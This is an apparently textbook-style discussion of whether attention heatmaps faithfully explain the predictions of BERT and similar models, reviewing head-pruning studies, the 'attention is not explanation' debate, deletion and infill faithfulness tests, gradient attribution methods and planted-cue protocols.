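Disabling either of the two FrameNet heads did not lower accuracy on any GLUE task, so Kovaleva and colleagues inferred that fine-tuned BERT does not rely on the semantic links that these heads pick up. But the two heads have similar patterns in the published example, so each might compensate for the loss of the other. Disabling both at once would be a stronger test. Even if accuracy did not fall, other heads could be supplying the same information, or the GLUE examples might rarely depend on it.

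### Heads that match words shared by two sentences

Kovaleva and colleagues also found their best example of a pattern that makes sense to a reader and affects a model's score by disabling heads. Their STS-B and RTE models relied on the same two heads, the twelfth in layer 2 and the first in layer 4. The researchers inspected these heads' maps for a random set of inputs and found high weights on words that appear in both sentences. They think this "most likely" means that comparing the sentences word by word is a good strategy for both tasks.

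This is better evidence than a heatmap alone, because the researchers found the heads by their effect on the score before looking at the maps. It also fits the tasks, since sentences that share many words often have similar meanings, and a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words often follows from it. However, a model can use shared words as a shortcut, as models trained on MNLI do. An STS-B model that relied only on shared words would fail on the pair about the bird in the sink, whose sentences mean the same but share only "the", "is" and "in".

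The evidence does not show that the attention pattern explains the effect of disabling the heads. Kovaleva and colleagues do not count how often the weights fall on shared words, or check whether disabling the heads mainly changes the scores of pairs with many shared words. If the heads do match words, disabling them should lower the predicted similarity more for those pairs than for pairs with few shared words. The same two heads stood out in two models that started from the same pre-trained parameters, so the pattern may well come from pre-training. The researchers found no comparable interpretation for the heads that were important on other tasks.

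### Which heads survive pruning

Testing every combination of heads is impossible, since 144 heads have 2<sup>144</sup> possible subsets. Michel and colleagues therefore estimate each head's importance from gradients. They multiply the output of head *h* by a number ξ<sub>h</sub>, which is 1 in the ordinary model and 0 if the head is removed, and compute

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

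Here ℒ(*x*) is the loss on example *x*, and 𝔼 is the average over the examples. The score is high if slightly weakening the head would change the loss a lot. Taking the absolute value keeps examples where the head helps from cancelling out examples where it hurts. The method is fast because one forward and one backward pass per batch give the scores of all heads. But the slope at ξ<sub>h</sub> = 1 only estimates the effect of removing the head (ξ<sub>h</sub> = 0), and it is computed with every other head present.

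Prasanna and colleagues applied these scores to BERT-base on all nine GLUE tasks, with five random seeds each, and extended them to the feed-forward networks. In each round, they removed the 10% of heads and the one feed-forward network with the lowest scores. They continued as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original performance on the validation data.

The surviving heads usually varied considerably between copies of the model fine-tuned on the same task. If these heads held the knowledge that the task requires, they should be roughly the same in each copy. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.15 and 0.32. If half the heads survive in each run, two runs agree by chance on 50% of the heads, and these kappa values correspond to agreement on about 58% to 66%.

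The copies may solve the task in similar ways despite this low agreement, because most heads had similarly low scores in any round of pruning, and small differences decided which ones to remove. Importance is more stable within a single fine-tuned model. Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time from their MNLI model and measured the effects on two validation sets drawn from different kinds of text. The effects on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5. A head that matters in one fine-tuned copy will tend to matter for similar texts, but it may not matter in another copy.

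A head's importance also depends on which other parts of the model are present. When Prasanna and colleagues pruned only heads, 22% of the heads survived on average, compared with 49% when they also pruned feed-forward networks. They suggest that a model with fewer feed-forward networks has to rely more on its heads.

### Do the surviving heads have meaningful patterns?

Prasanna and colleagues examined the attention maps of heads that survived pruning in all five runs of a task. They used an image-recognition network to sort the maps into the five pattern types of Kovaleva and colleagues. They treated the heterogeneous type as the one that could reflect linguistic structure. The correlation between surviving in every run and having a heterogeneous map was 0.015, or 0.025 with norm-based maps. Many of the surviving heads had diagonal maps, which show attention only to neighbouring words.

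This is good evidence that the general shape of a head's map doesn't show how important the head is. It is weaker evidence about linguistic knowledge, because the types describe only the shape of a map. The network also made mistakes, with an F1 of 0.81 on ordinary maps and 0.74 on norm-based ones.

On three tasks, apparently QNLI, MRPC and QQP, many of the surviving heads still showed vertical stripes in norm-based maps. These maps usually give special tokens a smaller role because their value vectors are short, so the remaining stripes suggest that the tokens contribute something substantial in those heads. They might broadcast information that many tokens need. Prasanna and colleagues take the stripes as a sign that special tokens are crucial, but can't explain why the pattern is less common on MNLI. A reader who assumes that every [SEP] stripe marks a head doing nothing could therefore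 miss some of the heads that a model depends on.

The researchers also built small networks from the heads and feed-forward networks that survived in every run, and others of the same size from the parts least likely to survive. They reset both to their pre-trained parameters and fine-tuned them again:

| Task | Full model | Parts that always survived | Parts least likely to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
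| MNLI | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| SST-2 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| QQP | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| QNLI | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| CoLA | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| STS-B | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

The scores are accuracies, except for CoLA and STS-B, which use correlations. The two kinds of network did about equally well on six of the nine tasks, including the first three in the table. Prasanna and colleagues conclude that unique linguistic information is not the reason the surviving parts survived. That is plausible for MNLI or SST-2. But on CoLA, the GLUE task most directly about grammar, the surviving parts scored 0.49 and the other parts only 0.13, so something in the surviving parts was hard to replace. It may be in the feed-forward networks, since the experiment does not separate their contribution from that of the heads.

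### "Attention is not explanation"

A similar dispute concerns simpler networks, in which attention weights feed into the prediction much more directly. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer then computes one weight per word, and the classifier uses the weighted sum of the vectors. Each text has only one row of weights, so the heatmap looks like a direct account of what the classifier used.

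They argued that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the ranking of the words by attention with rankings by gradient and by how much the output changed when they left each word out. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. This table gives the averages for the first of the two classes in each dataset:

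| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradients | BiLSTM, leaving words out | Averaging network, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| AG News | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

GLUE's SST-2 comes from SST. A τ of 0.40 means that attention and gradients agree on which word is more important in 70% of word pairs, compared with 50% for random rankings. They agree on about 85% in the averaging network, which processes each word separately before weighting it. Jain and Wallace suspect the difference arises because a BiLSTM's vector for one word can contain information from all the others.

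The low correlations could partly be noise from ranking unimportant words, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge. But such noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and the effects of leaving words out, and on nearly every dataset those two measures correlated considerably more strongly with each other than either did with attention. Neither is a perfect measure of a word's importance, and the few most important words might still receive the most attention.

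Jain and Wallace also tested whether different attention weights would have changed the prediction. They kept the word vectors fixed, shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, and recorded the median change in the output. This change was often small, even when one word had held most of the weight. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. The weights they found were often almost completely different. In a negative film review, for example, the BiLSTM gave "waste" a large weight and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. A different set of weights, which emphasised "was", gave the same probability. The researchers argue that a heatmap highlighting "waste" is therefore a misleading explanation of the model's prediction.

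The main exception was a task in which the network had to find signs of diabetes in hospital records. When it predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights changed the output substantially. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are strong evidence of diabetes, so the prediction fails if attention moves away from them.

### Removing the item with the largest weight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set a lower standard, asking only whether the weights show which vectors matter to the layer that combines them. They trained networks to classify questions by topic and reviews by rating. Their main design applies attention to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. They set one sentence weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the classifier again.

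Removing the sentence with the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random sentence. The exceptions tended to occur when the two weights were close. But in 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. Serrano and Smith find this surprising because most documents have ten sentences or fewer. They think several sentences often contain enough evidence for the same answer, which would also explain many of Jain and Wallace's results.

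They therefore removed items one after another until the predicted class changed. Ranking the items by attention usually required fewer removals than a random order. Ranking them by the gradient of the model's decision with respect to each attention weight often required fewer still. In 10 of the 16 trained models whose encoders mix information between words, the gradient order needed a smaller set than the attention order for more than half of the texts. Attention weights in these networks identify the items that matter better than chance, but gradients are often better for finding the smallest set that changes the decision.

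### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's comparison with other measures convincing but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, so it might never produce weights that were chosen separately for each text. They also argue that a heatmap can offer *an* explanation without being the only possible one. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, which the network reduces to a single probability, so it is unsurprising that many combinations of weights give the same result.

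Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) propose first checking whether a network needs attention at all. They compared ordinary BiLSTMs with ones trained with uniform attention weights. On AG News, F1 was 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with uniform ones. They excluded AG News and 20 Newsgroups from further tests because an attention map can hardly explain success on a task that does not need attention.

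They then used the BiLSTM's weights to guide a simpler network that looks at each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they should be of no use to it. The table gives F1 scores for both experiments:

| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, uniform weights | Simple network, uniform weights | Simple network, own weights | Simple network, BiLSTM's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
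| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 |

The BiLSTM's weights were the best of the three guides on every dataset, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. The result does not show that the BiLSTM relied on those words, because its word vectors also contain context that the simple network does not receive. The differences are also very small on SST, the dataset closest to GLUE, where learned weights improved the BiLSTM by 0.009 and the simple network by 0.012.

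Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight networks from different random seeds to see how much attention weights vary with the seed alone. The weights were similar across seeds on SST but varied a lot for patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less remarkable.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply does not justify taking heatmaps at face value. They confirm that researchers can train models to show misleading attention while making nearly the same predictions, although such weights were usually much worse guides for the simple network. They say this should make people cautious about using attention to find the one faithful explanation of a prediction. Their defence of attention is stronger for explanations that only have to be plausible.

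*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that all three papers examine whether attention weights faithfully show how responsible each input word is for the prediction. It questions why anyone would use attention for this when other methods exist for exactly that purpose. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, expects the debate to continue for some time.

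### What carries over to BERT

Jain and Wallace tested recurrent, averaging and convolutional networks, and they warn that other forms of attention may behave differently. Their results therefore don't automatically apply to BERT, but some of the reasons behind those results can.

The problem of mixed word vectors is even greater in BERT, which mixes information between tokens in eleven layers before it computes the last attention map. Results from the averaging network suggest that attention agrees well with other measures only when each vector still represents one word. As one would expect, Abnar and Zuidema found a correlation of only 0.09 between raw attention and gradients on SST-2 in a smaller version of BERT.

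The results on alternative weights apply less directly to BERT. In the BiLSTM, changing the weights changes the only vector that the classifier receives. In BERT-base, changing one head leaves 143 others and the residual connections in place, so a stable prediction may only mean that other parts compensated. For long inputs, however, the identifiability proof shows that alternative weights always exist that produce exactly the same head output, which is a stronger result than Jain and Wallace's for recurrent networks.

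The finding that some tasks don't need attention doesn't apply to BERT as a whole. A BiLSTM passes information between words as it reads, but in BERT only attention does this. If every head's output were zero, the final [CLS] vector, and therefore the prediction, would be the same for every text of the same form. The pruning experiments show, however, that BERT can do without many individual heads.

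The two experiments with uniform weights also measure different things. Kovaleva and colleagues changed the weights after training, which can produce vectors unlike those the rest of the model was trained on. *Explainability for Large Language Models* notes that changing weights without retraining can bias an evaluation. Wiegreffe and Pinter avoided this problem by training their networks with uniform weights from the start, but this produces a different model. Their method tests whether a network can learn the task without a given attention pattern. To explain a prediction, researchers need to know whether the existing model used that pattern, so they have to change the weights in that model, preferably with several kinds of replacement.

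### Redistributing attention in generative models

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried increasing attention instead of removing it. In four text-generating models (GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two sizes of LLaMA-3.2), they added up to 2.0 to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark before the softmax, in all heads and layers. They expected this to help the models use earlier text.

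At the strongest setting, the average weight on these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. Performance in GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA did not change significantly. The larger LLaMA got worse by up to 5.0 percentage points, but this is based on only two random seeds. OPT improved by an average of 1.6 points over distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse over longer distances. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does rather than determining it, and that function words matter through the information in their vectors.

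The conclusion agrees with the experiments on BERT, but this test supports it only weakly. The researchers confirmed the shift in attention only for tokens five positions away, not at the longer distances where they report no benefit. In the smaller LLaMA, the average weight rose only from 0.0112 to 0.0139. Adding 2.0 to a score should usually raise the weight much more. If function words hold 40% of the weight in a row, for example, it should double the weight of each one. The researchers also report the effects as changes in "degradation", which they define as the fall in attention with distance. Their account of the experiment does not explain how they scored the predictions.

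## Testing heatmaps by deleting words and by planting known cues

Researchers can also test a heatmap by changing the text instead of the model. One way is to delete the highest-scoring words, as Ferrando and colleagues did for ALTI. If the heatmap is accurate, this should greatly lower the probability of the predicted class.

Suppose a fine-tuned BERT gives "that , in itself , is extraordinary ." a probability of 0.98 of being positive. One heatmap ranks "extraordinary" first, followed by "itself" and "is". Another ranks the full stop first, followed by the first comma and "extraordinary". A researcher deletes the top words of each ranking one by one and runs the model again each time. With invented probabilities, the results might be:

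| Words deleted | Probability of "positive", first heatmap | Probability of "positive", second heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The average drop is 0.46 for the first heatmap and 0.16 for the second, so the first did better at identifying what the model used. Over *N* texts, the usual measure is

$$\text{AOPC}(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i-\tilde y_i\big)$$

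Here *y*<sub>i</sub> is the probability of the predicted class for text *i*, and *ỹ*<sub>i</sub> is its probability after the researcher deletes the top *k*% of tokens. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, computed this for *k* from 10 to 90 and reported the area under the curve. They also ran the test in reverse, deleting the lowest-scoring tokens first, in which case a good ranking should produce a small drop.

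### Evidence for and against a label

An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot mark a word as evidence against a label. In "by no means a great movie , but it is a refreshingly forthright one .", a head might give "no" and "forthright" the same weight, although "no" should count against "positive" and "forthright" for it. Attention weights and rollout scores are also the same whichever label a reader wants to explain. Han and colleagues confirmed this for both methods by comparing the word rankings for different labels on SST-2 and three other review datasets.

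Gradients can supply the missing sign. If *f*<sub>c</sub> is the model's score for label *c* and *x*<sub>i</sub> is the input vector of word *i*, gradient × input gives the word the score

$$s_i=\nabla_{x_i}f_c\cdot x_i$$

Suppose "forthright" has the input vector (2, −1) and the gradient of the "positive" score at that word is (0.5, 0.3). The word's score is the dot product of the two, 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, so it counts for "positive". If "no" has the vector (1, 2) and the gradient there is (0.2, −0.6), its score is 0.2 − 1.2 = −1.0, so it counts against. The length of the gradient measures only how sensitive the "positive" score is to changes in the word's vector. *The elephant in the interpretability room*, by Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova, distinguishes this sensitivity from the effect of the word that is actually there.

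A gradient can also be close to zero at a word that matters a great deal. Take a model with one input number, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. For an input of 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient × input, even though the input is the only reason for the output. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient over *m* steps between a baseline *b* and the real input:

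$$s_i=(x_i-b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i}f_c\Big(b+\frac{k}{m}(x-b)\Big)$$

With a baseline of 0, about half the steps have a gradient of 1 and the rest have a gradient of 0, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole output. With a baseline of 1, the score would be 0, because the output does not change between 1 and 2. For text, researchers typically use vectors of zeros or repeated [MASK] tokens as the baseline, and the choice can affect the ranking.

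Attention weights can be combined with gradients too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, multiply each weight in the last layer's [CLS] row by the gradient of the predicted label's score with respect to that weight, an approach they take from work by Hao and others in 2021. For a single head, the chain rule gives

$$s_j=\alpha_j\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial \alpha_j}=\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial o}\cdot(\alpha_j v_j)$$

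where α<sub>j</sub> is the weight from [CLS] to token *j*, *v*<sub>j</sub> is the token's value vector and *o* is the head's output for [CLS]. The right-hand side shows how far the token's contribution points in the direction that raises the label's score. A [SEP] token with a large weight and a tiny value vector therefore gets a score near zero, and a contribution that lowers the label's score gets a negative one. Norm-based analysis handles the first case but not the second. The method still treats the last layer's vector at "forthright" as if it belonged to that word alone.

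TransAtt (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) covers all the layers. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the label's score among the inputs of each layer in turn. It then combines the resulting relevance scores with the gradients of the attention weights and joins the layers by rollout. On SST-2, its rankings for the two labels differed considerably, with a Kendall's τ of 0.34.

### The case for attribution methods

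Bastings and Filippova question the use of attention to find the words behind a prediction. They think the people looking for those words are usually developers trying to understand or improve a model. Attribution methods such as integrated gradients suit that purpose better because they follow the computation from the input words to the label's score, while attention weights describe only one point in between. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers sometimes judge attention by its agreement with gradients, since those researchers could use the gradients directly.

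Convenience is also a weak reason to use attention, because computing the gradient takes only one line of code in common software and one backward pass through the model. Occlusion is slower. It blanks out each word in turn and records the change in the label's score, so it needs one run per word plus one for the original text.

Bastings and Filippova's argument is about which method to use for scoring how much each input word mattered to a prediction. They do not object to studying what attention heads do. They do not recommend a particular attribution method either, and they mention evidence that some are unreliable. They also point out that a list of word scores is a very limited explanation of a nonlinear model. Their argument is convincing about what the methods are designed to measure, but whether gradients rank words better for a given model has to be tested, and the results are mixed.

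### Deletion results for BERT

Han and colleagues compared twelve methods on BERT-base models fine-tuned on SST-2, IMDB, and Amazon and Yelp reviews. This table gives the deletion scores of six of them on SST-2 and IMDB. "Raw attention" means the weights from the last layer.

| Method | SST-2, highest first | SST-2, lowest first | IMDB, highest first | IMDB, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.386 | 0.249 | 0.335 | 0.158 |
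| Attention rollout | 0.329 | 0.373 | 0.339 | 0.126 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.109 | 0.681 | 0.075 | 0.709 |
| TransAtt | 0.432 | 0.215 | 0.458 | 0.061 |
| AttCAT | 0.461 | 0.205 | 0.644 | 0.119 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.654 | 0.147 | 0.738 | 0.047 |

AttCAT multiplies each token's vectors by their gradients and by attention weights, layer by layer. Contrast-CAT is Han and colleagues' own refinement of it.

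The comparison includes no random ranking, but a random order should score the same whether the top-ranked or bottom-ranked tokens are deleted first, so the difference between the two scores can be used to check a method against chance. On SST-2, raw attention scores 0.137 higher when its top tokens are deleted first, so it contains some information about which words matter. Rollout scores 0.044 lower, so its ranking is no better than chance on these short sentences. On the longer IMDB reviews, both methods do clearly better than chance but still much worse than AttCAT.

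The results for attention × gradient look reversed. Deleting its *lowest*-scoring tokens first gives 0.681 on SST-2, more than Contrast-CAT achieves by deleting its highest-scoring tokens first. Attention × gradient would be about as good as Contrast-CAT on all four review datasets if its ranking were flipped. A sign error would produce this pattern. For example, the loss falls as the label's score rises, so a program that used the gradient of the loss instead of the score would flip the sign. Han and colleagues do not discuss the reversal. Their table is therefore poor evidence against gradient-weighted attention, and might be evidence in its favour.

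Contrast-CAT's large lead also needs some explanation. To explain why a model labelled "It is very slow." negative, the method takes training sentences with a score below 0.001 for "negative", such as "It is a whole lot of fun". It then subtracts their vectors from those of the review, in order to remove content that has nothing to do with the label:

$$I_i=\sum_{l=1}^{12}\hat\alpha_i^{\,l}\;\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_i^{\,l}}\cdot\big(A_i^{\,l}-R_i^{\,l}\big)$$

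In layer *l*, token *i* has vector *A*<sub>i</sub><sup>l</sup> and average attention weight α̂<sub>i</sub><sup>l</sup>, and *R*<sub>i</sub><sup>l</sup> is the corresponding vector from the reference sentence. Thirty reference sentences give thirty maps. The method runs a deletion test on each map, keeps those that score at least one standard deviation above the mean, and averages them.

Contrast-CAT thus chooses its maps with much the same test that later ranks it against other methods. Without this selection, its average score over the four datasets falls from 0.696 to 0.556. TIS, the next best method, averages 0.534, so most of the lead comes from the selection step. The final maps can still identify words the model responds to, since deleting the words they rank highest quickly lowers the probability. But the comparison is uneven, because raw attention might also improve if someone drew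 a map for each of the 12 heads in the last layer and kept only those that passed a deletion test.

### Deleting words or replacing them

Deleting "extraordinary" from the example leaves "that , in itself , is .", which a reviewer wouldn't write. If the probability of "positive" drops, it may be because the model has never seen such text, as Bastings and Filippova warn. The problem gets worse as the test deletes more words.

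Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested how much this matters. Their test reverses the usual one by keeping the top 20% of tokens and changing all the others. One version deletes the others. The second version, which they call retrieval infill, replaces them with tokens drawn from other examples in the dataset, leaving out tokens that indicate a label. The replacement keeps the text at its original length but does not make it read naturally. If *s*(*x*) is the prediction score for the full text, *s*(∅) the score for an empty one and *s*(*r*) the score after the change, the share of the prediction that survives is

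$$\text{NSR}=\frac{s(r)-s(\varnothing)}{s(x)-s(\varnothing)}$$

In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive" and an empty text 0.50, a difference of 0.28. Deleting every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives a score of 0.72, which preserves 79% of that difference. Replacing the other words instead produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61 and preserves only 39%.

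Basu and Chakraborty then repeat the procedure with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the heatmap's tokens beat. A random ranking would have a win rate of about 50%, and Basu and Chakraborty treat anything above 60% as faithful. They tested seven models, averaging each model's attention weights over all layers and heads. The second dataset in this table, e-SNLI, is an entailment dataset with the same three labels as MNLI:

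| Model | SST-2, others deleted | SST-2, others replaced | e-SNLI, others deleted | e-SNLI, others replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 | 52.4 | 64.0 | 68.2 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 | 45.5 | 66.6 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 | 52.7 | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 85.2 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 | 59.6 | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Mistral | 57.5 | 56.1 | 71.1 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 | 53.9 | 63.7 | 65.5 |

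For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention has one of the highest win rates in the study when the test deletes the words the heatmap doesn't highlight, but does worse than random when the test replaces them. A researcher who ran only one version would reach a conclusion that the other contradicts. Both versions produce text unlike the model's normal input, so neither result is reliable.

That 44-point gap is exceptional, however. For the other six models on e-SNLI, the two versions differ by at most 11 points. Switching versions moved attention across Basu and Chakraborty's 55% threshold for positive evidence in five of the 28 combinations of model and English dataset. On the long IMDB reviews, replacing words usually gave a higher win rate than deleting them, probably because deleting four fifths of a long review damages it so badly.

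The results also raise doubts about gradient methods. In the word-deletion test, explanations did worse than random in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. For Llama 3.1, the gradient method ranked "a" above "gorgeous" and "seductive".

All seven models are generative. They process text from left to right and respond to a written prompt, so the prompt's wording also affects the results. Across five prompts for SST-2, the win rate of GPT-2's attention ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. The highest rate came from a prompt with which GPT-2 classified only 52% of the reviews correctly, about the same as guessing. A BERT classifier has no prompt and nearly always learns the task, so these win rates are weak evidence of how well its heatmaps would do.

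Basu and Chakraborty also ran a smaller test on BERT-base. On SST-2, keeping the top tokens gave a score of 0.398 for attention, 0.394 for gradients, 0.492 for integrated gradients and 0.617 for LIME. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for many altered copies of the text. It beat random tokens significantly in 11.4% of sentences, and the other three methods did so in none. On IMDB, attention beat random tokens significantly in 33.2% of reviews and gradients in 57.4%.

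The 0% scores on SST-2 are weaker evidence against attention than they seem. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/101. If Basu and Chakraborty applied their stated correction for multiple testing across all 500 sentences, at least 50 sentences would have needed that minimum *p*-value for any to count as significant. Attention could therefore have picked out the right words in several dozen sentences and still scored 0%.

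### A fairer amount of deletion

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a different flaw in tests that blank out words at random, using each word's score as its chance of staying. These tests keep more of the text for methods with high average scores, which alone makes those methods look better. On IMDB reviews, the tests kept an average of 80 words with random scores and only 17 with raw attention. Huang and Chan therefore raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that the expected share of words kept is the same for every method.

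They applied the corrected test to two generative models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral. On SST-2, raw attention from the last layer did better than random scores when the test kept high-scoring words (0.592 against 0.549 for one model, 0.453 against 0.317 for the other), but worse when the test removed them (0.296 against 0.312, and 0.336 against 0.466).

In the removal test on this dataset, random scores ranked second of nine methods for one model and first for the other, so the test can hardly show which of the other eight is most faithful. Huang and Chan's own method had the best average on the removal test over five datasets, but no method dominated when the test kept high-scoring words instead of removing them.

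Both studies support comparing heatmaps with random rankings and changing the text in more than one way. If deleting a heatmap's top words affects an SST-2 model's predictions more than deleting random words, and the same holds for replacing them, those words probably matter to the model. If the two results conflict, the test is inconclusive.

### Cues that researchers know about

Deletion tests would be easier to judge if researchers already knew what a model relied on. For entailment, they have a fair idea from two well-known studies of the data and the models.

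The first, by Gururangan and others in 2018, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. The classifier labelled about 53% of MNLI examples correctly, compared with about a third for guessing. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in their wording, and negation words in particular were common in contradictions. The study didn't test attention weights, but it shows how a heatmap could be faithful and still mislead. If a model predicts "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains "not", a heatmap that highlights "not" correctly identifies the word behind the prediction. A reader would probably conclude that the model had compared the two sentences and understood the negation, and the heatmap would look the same if it had. Running the model again without the premise would help to distinguish the two cases, because a model that relies only on the clue should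 still predict "contradiction".

The second study, by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen in 2019, introduced a test set called HANS. Many of its sentence pairs share all or nearly all their words but differ in meaning, such as "The critic was praised by the director" and "The critic praised the director." Models fine-tuned on MNLI, including BERT, tended to label such pairs as entailment, which suggests that they relied on shared words to predict entailment. HANS tests only predictions, so it provides no direct evidence about attention either.

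Word overlap is also hard to show in a heatmap of the [CLS] row, because it is a relation between words rather than a property of any one word. The row can make "critic" dark in both sentences, but it cannot show that the model used the match between them. The full map of a head could show this, as the maps of the shared-word heads on STS-B and RTE seemed to. A good test would be to disable such heads in an MNLI model and check whether its errors on HANS disappear.

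Planting a cue removes most of the doubt that natural cues leave about what the model used. A researcher could add a nonsense word to many of the positive training reviews and none of the negative ones, then fine-tune the model. If adding the word to a new negative review changes the prediction to "positive", the model relies on the word, and any faithful explanation of that prediction should rank it at or near the top.

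Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed a protocol of this kind for text classifiers, with two measures of how well a method's ranking reveals the shortcut. They compared many versions of four popular attribution methods and found that versions earlier researchers had dismissed as inferior sometimes revealed the shortcuts better than the recommended ones. A developer who chooses integrated gradients over attention on principle could therefore still miss a shortcut by choosing poor settings.

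The planted-word protocol tests attribution methods such as LIME and integrated gradients rather than attention heatmaps, but it would suit heatmaps well. In Jain and Wallace's diabetes result, changing the attention weights mattered most where a few words decided the answer, which suggests that attention might do quite well on this test. Finding a planted word would not show that attention can also reveal a cue such as word overlap, which no single word carries.

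### Training attention to match experts

If heatmaps highlight the wrong words, one remedy is to train the model to highlight the right ones. Chen and colleagues tried this with BERT and RoBERTa models that detect biased wording in news sentences. Experts had marked the words that made a sentence biased, on average 1.7 tokens out of 31. During fine-tuning, the researchers added a second term to the loss:

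$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+0.5\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\bar a_i-r_i)^2$$

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the experts marked token *i* and 0 otherwise, and *ā*<sub>i</sub> is the token's attention weight in the last layer's [CLS] row, rescaled so that the row's smallest weight becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. They then used AUROC to measure how well different maps matched the experts' marks on new sentences. AUROC is the chance that a marked token scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores would average 0.5.

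| Model | [CLS] attention, ordinary training | [CLS] attention, trained on marks | Attention × gradient, ordinary training | Attention × gradient, trained on marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.523 | 0.476 | 0.583 | 0.566 |
| BERT-large | 0.554 | 0.487 | 0.621 | 0.535 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.492 | 0.575 | 0.687 | 0.674 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.470 | 0.512 | 0.620 | 0.661 |

With ordinary training, the [CLS] row is close to random in all four models, but multiplying by the gradient improves the match in every case. This improvement makes it less likely that gradient-weighted attention naturally ranks words backwards, as it appeared to in the deletion test.

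Training on the experts' marks improved the [CLS] rows of both RoBERTa models but worsened those of both BERT models. The scores vary a lot between sentences (standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3), so the smaller differences may not be reliable. Even so, it is surprising that BERT did not clearly gain from being trained directly on the marks.

The added loss may be part of the reason. Because so few tokens are marked, a model can reduce this loss a good deal by pushing nearly all the weights in a row towards the minimum and leaving one peak anywhere. If the loss includes special tokens, the peak could be on [SEP], where BERT often puts its weight anyway. In a row of 31 tokens with two marks, a single peak on [SEP] gives a loss of 3/31, or about 0.10. Spreading the rescaled weights evenly between 0 and 1 would give a loss of about 0.33.

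Closer agreement with the experts would have made the maps more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. Chen and colleagues tested faithfulness separately. They masked the words that the experts had marked, restored the original outputs of up to 30 attention heads, and measured how much of the model's ability to separate biased from unbiased sentences returned. Models whose maps agreed better with the experts did not consistently recover more of this ability. However, eight trained models are too few to rule out a relationship, and the test evaluates sets of heads, not the words in a heatmap.

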